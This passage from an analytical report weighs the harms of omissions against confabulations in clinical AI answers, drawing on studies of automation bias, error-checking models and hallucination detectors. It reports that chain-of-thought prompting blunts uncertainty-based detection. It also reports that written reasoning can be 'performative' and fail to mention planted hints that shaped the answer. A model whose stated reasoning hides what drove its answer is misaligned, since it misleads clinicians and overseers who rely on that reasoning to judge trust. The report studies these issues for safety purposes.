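The 80% figure probably overstates the danger. The marking program often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The harm figures are also based on the assumption that the reader treats the advice as a complete plan.

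In a randomised study by the same team, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they left out many suitable actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the suggestions GPT-5.4 gave them. Their plans must therefore have contained suitable actions that the model had left out. Expert readers can fill some gaps in a model's answer, but the study doesn't show whether these doctors noticed the gaps or would have thought of the actions anyway.

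The harm from an omission also depends on the model and the question, so no single figure can represent it. *IatroBench* (2026) scores this harm from 0 to 4 across 60 medical scenarios. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs and Claude's Opus model averaged 0. In a scenario from another group, GPT-5.2 averaged 0 and Opus averaged 1.2.

Studies of medical summaries offer little help in judging how much harm each kind of error does. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 of them in which only one analysed the risks to patients. The checklist also quotes hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, a range so wide that differences in task and definition must explain much of it.

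### When the system stays silent

People tend to let an automated aid replace their own search for information, which psychologists call automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The person makes this omission, but an incomplete answer from a model can cause it. If a summary of a patient's consultations leaves out an unresolved recommendation, the clinician may assume there is none.

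Commission errors can be frequent even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In another study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians did not correct a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

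These results support the part of Basu's argument about confabulation, that a definite wrong answer can override an expert's own judgement, but they don't show that a missing answer is safe. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Such advice ends the search, and a summary that doesn't mention a problem might do the same. An answer of "I cannot tell" leaves the question open if the reader takes it seriously.

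The same article reports that people catch the fewest errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The benefit of the structured prompt could therefore weaken over time, because with only one confabulation in 301 answers, clinicians might come to trust the system and stop checking, and its incomplete answers would then do more harm. Most research on automation bias concerns older tools, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians also followed a language model's wrong advice.

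### Automated checks for missing steps

A second model could check the first model's reasoning, but it also has trouble detecting omissions. Park and colleagues gave their flawed chains to six models, which caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of inventions, but only 30% to 68% of omissions, depending on the model. Omissions are harder to detect because the checker must work out what should have been there, whereas contradictions and inventions appear in the text.

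The checker caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. When asked specifically about missing steps, it caught 90% of omissions but flagged half of the sound chains. A hospital that used this last prompt would have to review many good answers to find the bad ones.

### How written steps weaken detectors

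Other detectors look for signs of a model's uncertainty in the probabilities it assigned to its own words, in its stated confidence, or in differences among several of its answers to the same question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these signs persist under step-by-step prompting.

They began with multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen option as the sign. The table shows accuracy and detection, first without and then with chain-of-thought prompting. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

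| Model and questions | Accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 86.0% → 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 79.8% → 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 80.0% → 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 78.2% → 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 73.1% → 68.3% |
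| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 71.8% → 64.2% |

The prompt raised accuracy in every row. The remaining errors became harder to pick out, probably because a model's final answer depends on the reasoning it has already written. If that reasoning says Gdansk shuts on 12 June, the model assigns "12 June" a high probability in the final answer, even though the date is made up. Any uncertainty about the date would show up earlier, where the model first wrote it.

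Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on three sets of factual questions and one set of news summaries, with four models, three step-by-step prompts and two ways of deciding whether an answer was right. Detection got worse in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. About half would get worse by chance if the prompts had no effect, so the harm is widespread but far from universal. The detectors' confidence scores also became less accurate in most settings.

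In one example, Cheng and colleagues asked a model for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With a step-by-step prompt, the model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" but gave a wrong answer, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. They conclude that step-by-step prompting does the most harm to methods in which a model judges its own answer, and the least to methods that compare several answers.

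Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support this. Of the 96 combinations for each detector, detection got worse in 68 for a method that asks a model to check a response against other samples, and in 48 and 56 for the two methods that compare answers without asking the model's opinion. But the score based on the model's attention to its input had the fewest declines, 41. Subtracting the other counts from the total leaves only 42 for the method that asks the model how certain it is, which they name among the worst affected. These counts don't measure the size of each decline, however, so this method may have had fewer but larger declines.

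They also count every response that doesn't match the reference answer as a hallucination, which would include an "I don't know" or a correct answer that the scoring program didn't recognise. Their finding that step-by-step prompting makes hallucination less frequent is therefore about accuracy, and doesn't show whether the prompt replaced invented answers with abstentions.

A large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of detection. Suppose a detector catches half of the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gives when it answers directly. On ARC-Challenge, the detector would miss 4.75 errors per hundred questions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model makes only 2.3 errors per hundred, so fewer would go undetected even if the detector caught none of them.

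On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the gain is much smaller. Under the stricter scoring, the prompt cuts the model's errors from 69.7 to 65.0 per hundred. If the detector's success rate then dropped from 50% to below 46%, more errors would go undetected than before. Weaker detection therefore does the most harm on questions that depend on recalling a fact, where written steps help least.

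### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

Written reasoning can be complete and correct and still leave out what determined the answer. Suppose a model writes the full chain for order 52, from the pump to Gdansk to 3 and 4 July, but had already chosen those dates because they come first in the note. This is a third kind of omission, besides missing content in the answer and missing steps in the chain, and readers can't detect it by comparing the response with the note.

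Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for a sign of this in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning questions. After each written step, they used the model's internal numbers to estimate how likely it was to give the correct answer at that point. They counted the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated the answer. The internal estimate and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on average.

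Five programs then sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of the programs' detections, the model kept writing while its internal estimate hardly changed. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps" because of their timing. Such a step may be true, so it isn't necessarily a confabulation in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

To test whether these steps mattered, the team replaced their text with other text. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps reduced it more. Cutting a chain off at one of these steps left the model 7.8 points more accurate than cutting it off at a random step, but this is limited evidence because a random cut will sometimes fall before the model has worked out the answer.

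The method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one, which is when a reader most needs a warning. A model could also pass the 0.3 threshold while giving another answer a higher probability, although Li and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The study measures when a model settles on an answer, but not why. For evidence about causes, Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts and found that the models' explanations didn't mention them.

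Li and colleagues also found that the text tended to match the internal estimate less where chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark). This evidence is suggestive at best, because one planning benchmark accounts for much of the correlation, and a rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

A sensible chain of reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. This doesn't harm someone who needs only the answer, provided it is right, but it can mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. The quotations in Basu's structured prompt are more useful to such readers, because a clinician can compare a quoted entry with the record and see whether it supports the answer, however the model reached it.

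### When more omissions are worth it

Basu's results allow a rough calculation of whether the structured prompt is worth using. Over 301 questions, it produced 28 fewer confabulations, 8 fewer reasoning errors, 16 fewer correct answers and 52 more omissions than direct answering. These are the net counts calculated earlier from the published percentages.

Suppose that a confabulation, a reasoning error and an omission that nobody notices each cost 1. An omission that the reader notices costs 0.2, for the time spent checking, and a correct answer costs nothing. The prompt then saves 28 + 8 = 36. If readers notice a share s of the added omissions, these cost

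52 × (0.2s + 1 − s) = 52 × (1 − 0.8s).

This is less than 36 only if s is greater than 0.385, so the prompt is worth using only if readers notice more than about 38% of the added omissions. The 52 omissions already include the 16 lost correct answers, so I don't count those separately.

Readers would easily pass this threshold if most of the 52 were open abstentions, but they might not if most were incomplete answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed 39.4% of omissions. This matches the threshold almost exactly, but only by coincidence, since they were looking for skipped steps in moral arguments rather than gaps in answers about patients.

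The result depends heavily on the cost of a confabulation. The table changes that cost and keeps the others fixed.

| Cost of a confabulation | Share of added omissions that readers must notice |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | 74% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 1.25 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | None |

On these figures, a hospital that thinks an invented allergy is twice as harmful as a missed one should prefer the structured prompt. At that ratio, the prompt prevents 64 units of harm, more than the added omissions could cause even if nobody noticed any of them. The break-even ratio is about 1.57.

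The top row accounts for readers noticing some confabulations too. If they caught two in three, about the rate for invented details in Park and colleagues' experiment, and each one they caught caused a loss of 0.2, the average loss per confabulation would be 0.47. Readers would then have to notice nearly three-quarters of the added omissions. Much of the apparent benefit in Basu's argument comes from comparing a noticed omission with an unnoticed confabulation.

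The loss of 16 correct answers could be due to chance. Without that loss, the prompt would add 36 omissions and avoid 36 errors, and it would be worth using if readers noticed any of the omissions.

The calculation also depends on readers noticing the other 177 omissions equally often under both prompts. If the quotations made gaps easier to see, so that readers noticed ten percentage points more of those 177, the prompt would save another 14, and the threshold for the added omissions would fall from 38% to about 4%. If the longer responses hid the gaps, so that readers noticed ten points fewer, the threshold would rise to over 70%.
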